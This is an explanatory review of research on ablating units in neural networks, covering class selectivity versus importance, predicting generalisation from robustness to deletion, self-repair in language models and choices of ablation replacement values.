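In their discussion, Morcos and colleagues went beyond these measurements and suggested that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance". They based this on the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 and on their finding that batch normalisation, which usually improves networks, made units less selective.

A unit is harmful if deleting it lowers the loss. Selectivity and importance can be negatively correlated even if no unit is harmful, as long as the selective units help less than the others. The evidence from batch normalisation is also indirect, because it changes much else about a network besides the selectivity of its units.

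Kanda and colleagues found units whose deletion improved performance. In the earlier of their two AlexNet layers, 597 units with above-median selectivity lowered the loss when deleted. These were about 29% of the more selective half of the layer, so most selective units were not harmful even by this standard. The improvements were also very small. In the team's example, deleting a selective unit reduced the loss by about 0.05%.

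Kanda and colleagues then deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective and unselective units that remained. Networks with a mixture did better than networks with only one kind. They concluded that selective units do have a use, despite the title of their article.

The suggestion that selectivity might be harmful therefore needed a different kind of test. Leavitt and Morcos later tested it by changing how much selectivity networks acquired during training, rather than deleting units afterwards.

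Morcos and colleagues also wrote that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding a unit's optimal input, "may be misleading", and named activation maximisation as an example. If selective units are no more important than others, their preferred images could give people a false idea of what the network relies on. But the team did not produce or evaluate any such images in this experiment, so to extend their result to activation maximisation, they had to assume that the units with recognisable preferred images are the ones with a high selectivity index.

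Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and asked 333 volunteers whether the images in each set had an object, animal or place in common. Only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the next layer had image sets for which at least 80% of viewers said yes. The object that people named matched the class with the highest average activation 19% of the time in the next layer and never in the convolutional layer.

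For one convolutional unit, the volunteers all saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the unit's average activation was highest for the class "monitor", so the selectivity index would count it as a monitor unit.

A result about units with a high index therefore may not apply to units with recognisable preferred images. The volunteer study is a separate reason to be cautious about activation maximisation, because most of the images were not recognisable. Even a recognisable image did not show that the unit was a reliable detector. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet's hidden layers that responded to most images of one class without also responding to many images of other classes.

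Morcos and colleagues presented both suggestions as possibilities and called for further work, but other researchers soon treated them as the main message. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a reply published in June 2018, quotes both and calls them a "conclusion" that seems to go against earlier work on visualising units. It sets out to show that interpreting individual units is still meaningful.

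### Classes and features

The most important limitation, which Morcos and colleagues stated themselves, is that they measured selectivity for classes, such as cats or trucks, but not for features, such as edges, colours or textures. They thought their results might extend to features in general, because a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, but they left this open.

Selectivity for a feature and selectivity for a class differ most in early layers. A unit that responds only to vertical edges is highly selective, but trucks, ships and horses all have vertical edges, so its average activation may be similar for every class and its index close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mainly from the early layers, where units of this kind are common. The important "unselective" units there could include some that respond only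 to edges, and the experiment can't distinguish these from units that respond to a jumble of unrelated things.

Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita, who measured how strongly units in convolutional networks preferred edges at a particular angle. Deleting units with a strong preference reduced accuracy more than deleting units with a weak one. A researcher in Hubel and Wiesel's tradition would have expected this result. It is compatible with the findings on class selectivity, because the same unit can score high on one measure and low on the other.

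### The post about "cat neurons"

DeepMind published a blog post about the research on 21 March 2018, shortly before the conference where the paper appeared. In it, Morcos and Barrett wrote that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons". They contrasted a neuron that was active only for cats with one that was active for a seemingly random selection of images. Readers could click on neurons in a small network to delete them and watch the output change.

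The post is in some ways more cautious than the article. It omits both the idea that selective units could be harmful and the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. It describes the result as "little relationship between selectivity and importance", which is a fair summary of the three networks taken together. The post's advice to look beyond the neurons that are easiest to interpret also follows from the evidence.

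In another respect, the post claims more than the article, which is about class-selective units. The post uses "selective" and "easily interpretable" as if they meant the same thing, and omits the article's warning about features. A unit in the CIFAR-10 network might fire equally for all six animal classes and for none of the four vehicle classes. It would be easy to describe as an animal detector and would carry 0.97 bits of information about the class, but its selectivity index would be only 0.29. In the post's terms, it would be closer to a confusing neuron than to a cat neuron.

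The low-scoring units in the experiment may therefore have been a mixture of animal detectors, edge detectors and units that really are hard to interpret. Morcos and colleagues did not separate these groups, so they did not test whether interpretable units matter more than confusing ones. They would have needed to measure how interpretable each unit was, for example with judgements like those Gale and colleagues later collected from volunteers, and compare that with the damage from deleting the unit.

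The post's vocabulary nevertheless remained in use. Later that year, Barrett and colleagues wrote in their review that units critical to the network were "just as likely" to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which Morcos wrote with Matthew Leavitt after leaving DeepMind, contrasts highly selective units with "confusing, non-selective units". It adds that the selective units may be less important than the non-selective ones, a possibility the 2018 post did not mention.

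## Why do networks that memorise depend more on single directions?

In the first half of the 2018 study, before the measurements of selectivity, Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks generalise and others do not. When they deleted units at random, networks that had memorised their training labels lost accuracy faster than other networks. They proposed using this fragility to predict how well a network will do on new images.

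### Networks that fit random labels

The question came from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one, so one photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". A network can only memorise such labels, because nothing in the photographs predicts them. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set.

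On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, although the team had not adjusted the training settings for them. Networks could fit random labels even when the team replaced the photographs with pure noise. When the team randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect, but test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

These results ruled out several standard explanations of generalisation, including the idea that a network generalises because it is too limited to memorise its training set. Another was that networks generalise because of regularisation, which means techniques that discourage memorisation during training. Two of these techniques together raised test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the network's ability to generalise did not depend on them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*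 (2026) starts from the same experiment and still discusses the problem.

Zhang and colleagues had asked what distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that don't. Morcos and colleagues suggested that one difference is their sensitivity to deletion.

### Why memorising might make a network fragile

Their reasoning starts from description length, the amount of information needed to specify what a network has learned. A network that has found a pattern can apply it to thousands of photographs, while one that memorises has to store something about each photograph. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more directions. Deleting a direction at random is then more likely to remove one that the network uses.

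Suppose two networks each have a layer of 100 units, of which the pattern-finding network uses 20 and the memorising network uses 80. If an experimenter deletes five units at random from each layer, the chance of deleting at least one unit that the network uses is 68% in the first network and over 99.9% in the second.

Morcos and colleagues measured "reliance on single directions" by how much random deletions damage a network. On this argument, the memorising network uses more units than the other network does, although the phrase can suggest that it concentrates its work in a few vital ones.

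The argument also leaves out how much each hit matters, because it covers only how often a deletion hits a unit in use. A network that spread its information thinly over 80 units might lose very little from each deletion. Morcos and colleagues called the argument a "rough intuition" and tested it.

### Deleting more and more units

Their main test was cumulative ablation, which means deleting a growing share of the units and recording accuracy at each step. Amjad and colleagues point out that because units can duplicate each other, deleting several together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from deleting each one separately.

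Morcos and colleagues trained their three kinds of network on data with different shares of shuffled labels. They deleted units in ten random orders, from every layer of the MNIST network but only from the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on fully shuffled labels has no useful test accuracy to lose. Accuracy began near 100% and ended at chance for all the networks, but it fell significantly faster for those trained on shuffled labels. However, a network with more shuffled labels was sometimes more robust than one with fewer.

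On CIFAR-10, fixing a feature map at its average activation hurt performance more than setting it to zero. Amjad and colleagues found the reverse in a few of their own networks, so the shape of an ablation curve depends partly on which constant replaces the activations.

Deleting units tests only the directions that line up with single units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units at once, changing each activation aᵢ to

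aᵢ + σsᵢεᵢ,

where sᵢ is the unit's usual spread over the training set, εᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the noise level. This pushes the point representing a photograph along a random slanted line. As σ increased, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner. The fragility was therefore not peculiar to single units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which erased random directions instead of adding noise, likewise found only a small difference between units and random directions in their effect on overall accuracy.

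*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even networks trained on shuffled labels, an extreme case of memorisation, learn properties of the images. This can help them learn another task afterwards, but the training can also hurt because the later layers become specialised. Morcos and colleagues deleted feature maps only from the last three layers of their convolutional networks, so their curves may partly reflect this specialisation.

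The more important test therefore used 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. They differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best were more robust to deletions than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, robustness jumped abruptly between clusters of networks instead of changing smoothly with generalisation, perhaps because training had found only a few kinds of solution. Within clusters, networks that generalised better also tended to be more robust.

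### Predicting test accuracy without a test set

To compare many networks, Morcos and colleagues reduced each curve to the area under it. If A(f) is the accuracy after deleting a fraction f of the units, the area is

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(f) df.

Suppose an experimenter deletes none, a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of a network's units, and its accuracy at each stage is 100%, 98%, 90%, 60% and 10%. If we plot accuracy against the fraction of units deleted and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.76. For a more fragile network with accuracies of 100%, 60%, 25%, 12% and 10%, the area is 0.38.

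Computing this number requires only training data, so it might help researchers who have too few labelled examples to set some aside for testing. It could be used for early stopping, which means ending training before the network begins to memorise. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall when test loss and training loss began to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728.

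The area could also help researchers choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. The team trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. The team then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area:

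| The chosen setting was among the | Using the area | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| Best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

Choosing settings by this area rarely gave the best one but nearly always gave a good one. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was about one percentage point below the best network's. Morcos and colleagues called these experiments proofs of principle and said that harder datasets would need further work.

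### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout trains networks to withstand deletions by setting a random share of units to zero at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argued that a network could still memorise under dropout by storing copies of the same information in several units, and that training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout rate required.

Suppose a network stores the information for labelling one photograph in three units, any one of which is enough. A dropout rate of 20% removes all three in about 0.2³, or 0.8%, of training steps, so the network can still learn the label. If an experimenter later deletes 70% of the units, the chance of losing all three is 0.7³, or 34%.

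The team tested this with MNIST networks at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Whether the labels were true or shuffled, the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Those trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates, which suggests that their robustness came mostly from what they had learned. Networks with higher dropout rates took longer to fit shuffled labels and fitted them less well, so dropout did make memorising harder.

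Batch normalisation had a broader effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to deletion than those trained without it. Their feature maps were also less class-selective but had higher mutual information with the class, like the unit in the earlier table that fires for five classes instead of one. These results led the team to ask whether selective units are useful at all, and so to measure units' selectivity and importance.

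### Later tests of the prediction

Later work on predicting generalisation gives reasons for caution about the high correlation of 0.914. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks and warned against two common shortcuts. The first is comparing networks trained on different shares of random labels, because such networks are unlike those in ordinary use. The second is varying only one or two hyperparameters, because a hyperparameter can affect both the measure and generalisation even if the measure has no influence on generalisation.

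Both warnings apply to the 2018 experiments. The first set of networks had shuffled labels, and the 96 settings varied only learning rate and batch size. Even the 200 networks with true labels had different learning rates, which the team chose to produce a range of results.

Jiang and colleagues also trained their networks to the same training loss, because differences in that loss alone can predict generalisation. Morcos and colleagues instead gave every CIFAR-10 network 100 passes through the data. If networks with some settings fitted the training set less completely in that time, that could have lowered both their area and their test accuracy.

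Jiang and colleagues got good results with sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to a network's weights raise its training loss. The best version ordered about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. Sharpness is related to unit deletion, although Jiang and colleagues do not list deletion among the sources for their measures. Morcos and colleagues had pointed out the connection themselves, reasoning that a network whose loss barely changes when its weights move should also tolerate changes along single directions.

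Even good measures turned out to be unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from this collection and found that, in at least one experimental setting, each always predicted the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures as fragile.

The area under the ablation curve doesn't seem to have become standard in comparisons of generalisation measures. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) invited researchers to propose measures that predict generalisation. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, by the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), cites the 2018 study but gives no score for its measure. Their entry combined how tightly a layer's activations cluster by class with how often the network misclassifies a blend of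 two training images from the same class.

The idea of using a whole curve reappeared in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021). Schiff, Quanz and colleagues blended images by increasing amounts and summarised how accuracy fell. Their scores predicted generalisation better than the winning entry on most of the competition's eight tasks. Blending also worked better than adding random noise, so the kind of disturbance matters as well as the network's general robustness.

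The closest successor to the capacity argument removes weights instead of units. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the smallest fraction of a network's weights that they could keep without raising its training loss by more than 10%. Networks that needed a smaller fraction generalised better. To motivate the measure, they adapted an existing theorem about random pruning:

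expected gap ≤ √{[(1 − α)‖**w**‖²/2 + log(m/δ) + log c] / [2(m − 1)]}.

The gap is the difference between test error and training error, averaged over randomly pruned versions of the network. α is the largest share of weights that random pruning can remove without raising the loss by more than the allowed amount, ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training examples, c is the number of values of α tried, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. A larger α gives a smaller bound if the other quantities stay the same. For many large networks the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, so the evidence for this measure is mainly experimental.

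At least one paper, *AL2* (El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk, 2020), used the area itself to evaluate a new regularisation method on MNIST networks trained with 75% wrong labels. Late in training, the area was about 0.15 without regularisation, 0.16 with batch normalisation and 0.41 with dropout, so the benefit of batch normalisation that Morcos and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 did not appear here.

Their figures also show a problem with using the area to compare networks trained in different ways. A dropout network with 55% test accuracy had an area of 0.41, while an unregularised network with 84% accuracy had an area of 0.35. Dropout trains a network to withstand deletions, which can enlarge the area without improving generalisation as much.

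Damaging a network during training can help it generalise. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues removed filters at intervals as networks trained. Pruning methods that caused larger immediate drops in accuracy tended to produce higher final test accuracy, up to a point. Setting filters to zero for only 50 training steps gave a similar benefit, so the team concluded that pruning acts like added noise. The networks that recovered from greater damage were also less sensitive to changes in their weights, which fits the 2018 finding that robust networks generalise better.

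The order of deletion can reverse the result. In *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) took one class at a time, ranked the units in a late layer by how active they were for that class, and deleted the most active first. The networks that generalised well lost accuracy on the class sooner. In 80 networks trained on CIFAR-100, those that generalised well depended on a small group of highly active units for each class, while those that memorised used many more.

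That pattern is consistent with the capacity argument. Random deletions will often miss a small group of units, whereas deletions aimed at the group can disable the class quickly. Zhao and Zhang used two quantities based on such curves to estimate the gap between training and test accuracy. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.979 with the true gaps in the 72 networks used to fit the formula. Many of these networks were trained on partly random labels, so the warning from Jiang and colleagues applies to this figure too.

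## When does deleting a selective unit do damage?

Deleting a selective unit can sharply reduce a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues had measured damage over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a reply by Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, measured it for each class separately. The question affected earlier work by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, who had each helped write studies that found object detectors inside image networks.

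Zhou's team trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They deleted units one at a time and measured test accuracy.

### The bed unit

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Deleting it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on the classes "youth hostel" and "bedroom" by 23 and 15 percentage points.

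The test set has 200 photographs of each scene, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. The 23-point loss on youth hostels amounts to 46 photographs out of 73,000 and lowers that average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. The loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Together, these two classes account for roughly half of the total drop in overall accuracy.

Other units showed the same pattern. Deleting one that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when deleted, although overall accuracy never fell by as much as one point. A few classes improved slightly after each deletion, but the team saw no meaningful connection between those classes and the deleted units.

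Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes after each deletion exaggerates the damage somewhat, because chance alone will make some classes fall more than others. A comparison with random directions helps to correct for this. Let **a** be the list of activations in a layer and **r** a list of random weights with ‖**r**‖ = 1. Removing the direction **r** from the layer gives

**a**′ = **a** − (**r** · **a**)**r**.

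If the seventh entry of **r** is 1 and the rest are 0, this formula sets unit 7 to zero. If **r** is random, it changes every unit a little. Zhou's team rotated the layer's axes at random, which produced as many random directions as there were units, and deleted those directions one at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost more from deleting a unit than from deleting a random direction. The specialisation therefore belongs to the units themselves and is not just a result of choosing the worst class afterwards.

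### Selectivity and the worst-hit class

Zhou's team then tested whether a unit's selectivity index predicts the damage from deleting it. Deleting more selective units tended to do slightly less damage to overall accuracy, as in the original study, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class.

A negative correlation has opposite meanings in the reply and in the paper by Morcos and colleagues. The reply reports a negative correlation between selectivity and "accuracy drop" for the worst-hit class, yet according to its text, units more closely aligned with a class cause larger drops. Both can be true only if the plots record a drop as a negative number, such as −23 for youth hostels. The negative correlation therefore means that more selective units did more damage to that class when deleted. Morcos and colleagues used the rise in loss, which is positive when a deletion does harm, so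 their correlation of −0.428 on CIFAR-10 means that selective units mattered less.

Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, answered the reply in their 2018 review. They gave the correlation between selectivity and the worst class's accuracy drop as about −0.22 and called it "relatively weak", whereas Zhou's team had described the same relationship as particularly strong. The negative sign means that deleting more selective units tended to do more damage, but the selectivity ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the damage ranking. Barrett and colleagues noted that some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

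The correlation supporting Barrett and colleagues on this point is only 0.22, and part of it may follow from the definition of selectivity. Suppose deleting either of two units makes the network misclassify 40 more photographs. If the first unit responds to only one class, all 40 errors will probably fall in that class, lowering its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the second responds to ten classes, each might lose 2 points. Deleting the selective unit then does ten times as much damage to the worst-hit class, although the total damage is the same.

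The reply has stronger evidence that a unit's responses can help predict which class its deletion will harm most. Zhou's team trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of the Places network and tested it on units from two others. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier correctly predicted the most harmed class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. Using how closely the unit's activations matched labelled visual concepts, such as beds or windows, worked about equally well. A unit's responses therefore predict fairly well which class will be harmed most, even though the selectivity index is a poor guide to the amount of damage.

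Zhou's team also deleted several units in succession, each time removing whichever remaining unit most reduced accuracy on a given class. Five deletions lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and ten lowered it by more than 40, while the same number of random deletions had almost no effect. Because the team chose these units for the damage they did, the experiment shows that accuracy on a class can depend on a handful of units, but it doesn't show that those units are selective.

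How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. When Zhou's team added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the worst-class losses shrank in all the convolutional layers. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced that layer's losses much further and left fewer units that matched a recognisable concept, but losses rose in the layer before it. The original study's convolutional networks had batch normalisation, so their units may have been less specialised to begin with.

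The original measurements still stand, and Zhou's team said the two sets of results were compatible. But the reply contradicts the idea that researchers can ignore selective units because they contribute little to overall accuracy. If a network fails on bedrooms, for example, the bed unit is a good place to look for the reason.

### Units that cover for each other

Measuring each class separately does not solve the problem of units that duplicate each other. Let D(A) be the accuracy lost by deleting unit A alone and D(A, B) the loss from deleting both A and B. The quantity

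D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

is positive when two units cover for each other. If deleting either of two cat units costs 1 point but deleting both costs 30, the excess is 28 points.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such pairs in a very small network that recognised handwritten digits. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. Deleting one unit in the first layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each. Another unit mattered mainly for the digit 1, and deleting it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. More than half of all sixes were still recognised after either unit was deleted alone, but misclassified when both were deleted together.

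The single deletions in this network support Morcos and colleagues in one respect. The unit for the digit 1, which was the easiest to describe, mattered much less overall than the unit that served several digits. But the deletions did far more damage than in bigger networks. A layer of 20 units has less room for spare copies, although four of the 20 were still almost useless.

Amjad and colleagues found that redundancy differed greatly between layers of the same network. Their CIFAR-10 network had four hidden layers. In the third, which had 250 units, deleting a particular set of about 70 disabled the network, while deleting the other 180 had a negligible effect. In the fourth, which had 500 units, they had to delete about the 250 most informative units before the network could no longer classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. Deleting one unit at a time would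 therefore make almost every unit in the fourth layer look unimportant, however informative it was.

Conversely, units with no class selectivity can be essential to a network, as Amjad and colleagues show with an imaginary pair of units. Each unit is either on or off, and a photograph shows a cat if exactly one of them is on and a dog otherwise. Each unit can be on for half of the cats and half of the dogs, so that its class selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Together, though, the two units completely determine the class, so deleting either one would reduce the network to guessing.

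Even a large loss of accuracy after a deletion may be temporary if the network is retrained. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, and then retrained the later layers. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. One pass through the training data brought accuracy to within a percentage point of its original level. After repeated rounds that removed about 80% of a layer's filters, accuracy still came within four points. Ablation measures what a trained network currently depends on, which can differ from what it needs to do the task.

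### Networks that compensate for deletions

In large language models, other parts of the network can change their behaviour as soon as a component is deleted, without any retraining. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect*, a DeepMind study by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), is the clearest demonstration.

A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving every candidate word a score, called a logit. A higher logit makes a word more probable. Most current models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers process the information at each word separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the logits from the final total. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's direct contribution to a word's logit and compare it with how far the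 logit falls when they delete the layer. The two numbers would match if deleting the layer did not change the outputs of later layers.

McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. They expected the damage to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later ones. For most layers, the damage was smaller. When the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less.

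These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", deleting that layer would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The team named the effect after the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads when it lost one.

An earlier study of a smaller language model had found similar "backup" behaviour and suggested that dropout caused it. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They speculated that training might occasionally break components accidentally, and so favour networks that still work when this happens, but they had no evidence for this.

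Commenting directly on the 2018 ablation study, they argued that researchers need to examine how later parts of the network respond to a deletion, as well as measure its total effect. They added that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If that is right, ablation most severely underestimates the importance of those components.

The 70% figure does not apply to the 2018 results, though, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a language model during one kind of task, whereas Morcos and colleagues removed single feature maps from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues recorded only the final change in loss, so we cannot tell from their published results whether later layers compensated.

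Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at smaller components and more ordinary text. They removed single attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer, from several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word. If deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the deletion, and the model did better without the head.

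Some of this repair comes from rescaling the running total, not from later heads or neurons responding. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides that total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for about 30% of self-repair.

Another part may be ordinary processing that also happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added, and cancels more when that layer contributes more strongly. If a layer normally cancels 30% of its predecessor's output, deleting the predecessor removes only the other 70% from the running total. The experimenter would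 see a smaller loss than expected, even though the later layer was working as usual.

### Choosing a replacement value

The damage also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, zero did less harm than the unit's average activation, possibly because many units in such networks output zero for most images. For example, a unit that outputs 9 for cat photographs, which make up a tenth of the data, and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.9. Fixing it at zero changes its output only for the cat photographs, while fixing it at 0.9 also makes it weakly signal "cat" for the other 90%.

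In the networks that Amjad and colleagues tested, whether zero or the average was the better choice depended on the type of unit, the training method, the layer and the order of deletion. For example, zero was clearly better in the second layer of networks trained with dropout, while the average was sometimes better in the first layer.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared more options in three language models and the image classifier ViT. They argue that fixing a neuron at a constant can do harm by removing the information the neuron carried and by feeding later layers an unusual value that acts as noise. Every constant removes the same information, so the least damaging one should be the one that adds the least noise. They proposed using the neuron's most common activation, which they call its peak. For the cat unit above, the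 peak would be zero.

The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, after the team deleted a random half of its attention neurons. "Resampled" means each neuron received activations from an unrelated input.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
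| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The peak did slightly less damage than the other constants in the language models, and the three constants were statistically indistinguishable in ViT. Resampling did by far the most damage, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from inputs such as random characters and random pixels. McGrath and colleagues also resampled, but from other factual prompts, which are much closer to the original input.

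Setting a component's output to zero has a particular drawback in transformers because it can change the size of the running total. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. This happened because the rescaling step amplified the other contributions, which added more to the logit than removing the head subtracted.

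Later work therefore offers no universal replacement for zero. Zero is a reasonable choice for units that are usually inactive, but less so for components whose normal output is far from zero. Because the ranking of methods varies between models, a claim that one unit matters more than another is safer if it holds for several replacement values.

### Better predictors of importance

If class selectivity does not predict a unit's overall importance, another description of its responses might. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues tested two alternatives on recurrent networks, an older type of language network that reads text word by word. Some of the networks translated between languages, and others predicted the next word.

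For the first method, Dalvi and colleagues trained a separate, simple classifier to work out a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the network's activations. The classifier gives every neuron a weight for every label, and the team ranked neurons by the size of those weights. To keep the ranking from depending on arbitrary choices, they trained the classifier to minimise

prediction error + λ₁Σ|θ| + λ₂Σθ²,

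where θ stands for the classifier's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty pushes most weights to zero, which singles out specialised neurons. The second spreads weight across neurons that behave alike, so that the method does not keep one and discard its near-copies.

The team then set neurons to zero, citing Morcos and colleagues for the method. Amjad and colleagues reported that deleting highly ranked neurons harmed word labelling more than deleting the same share of low-ranked ones. Dalvi and colleagues also found that a few neurons carried most of the information about small, fixed categories such as conjunctions, while information about verbs and places was spread across more neurons.

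This result doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on image classifiers, even though neurons that track a describable property mattered here. The experiment measured damage to the added classifier, which the team had trained to use those neurons. It shows where the information can be read, but not whether the translation system used it.

The second method ranks neurons by how closely they recur across networks, without reference to grammar. Dalvi and colleagues trained several networks for the same task on different data, and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. They tested this ranking on the original task by deleting neurons from the top or the bottom of the list and measuring how far translation quality or next-word prediction fell. They report that the results supported the ranking. A neuron that several networks learn independently may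 therefore be more likely to matter, whether or not anyone can describe what it responds to.

In the reply by Zhou's team, the sum of a unit's absolute weights was the only property that predicted damage to overall accuracy. It also predicted damage to the worst-hit class. Engineers already used this sum for pruning.

This measure cannot be the whole explanation, because the size of a unit's weights is partly arbitrary. Consider a network whose units output the sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights, and any constant added to its input, by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the network's answers nor the damage from deleting the unit. But the sum of the unit's incoming weights becomes ten times larger. The sum can predict importance only to the extent that training leaves different units on comparable scales.

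Meyes and colleagues found a related predictor in their small digit networks, which was how much a unit's incoming weights had changed from their random starting values during training. Across 400 units in 20 further networks, the units whose weights had changed most tended to be the most important. The weights of the four nearly useless units in their original network had hardly changed, which suggests that those units never acquired a function during training.

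Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's largest weights are also its most important. Their paper, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, uses "neuron" to mean one weight, or connection between units. They ranked the weights by absolute size, and again by the accuracy lost when they set each one to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one list were also in the top tenth of the other. Unrelated lists would overlap by about 10%, so size is informative, but ranking by size misses most of the individually important weights.

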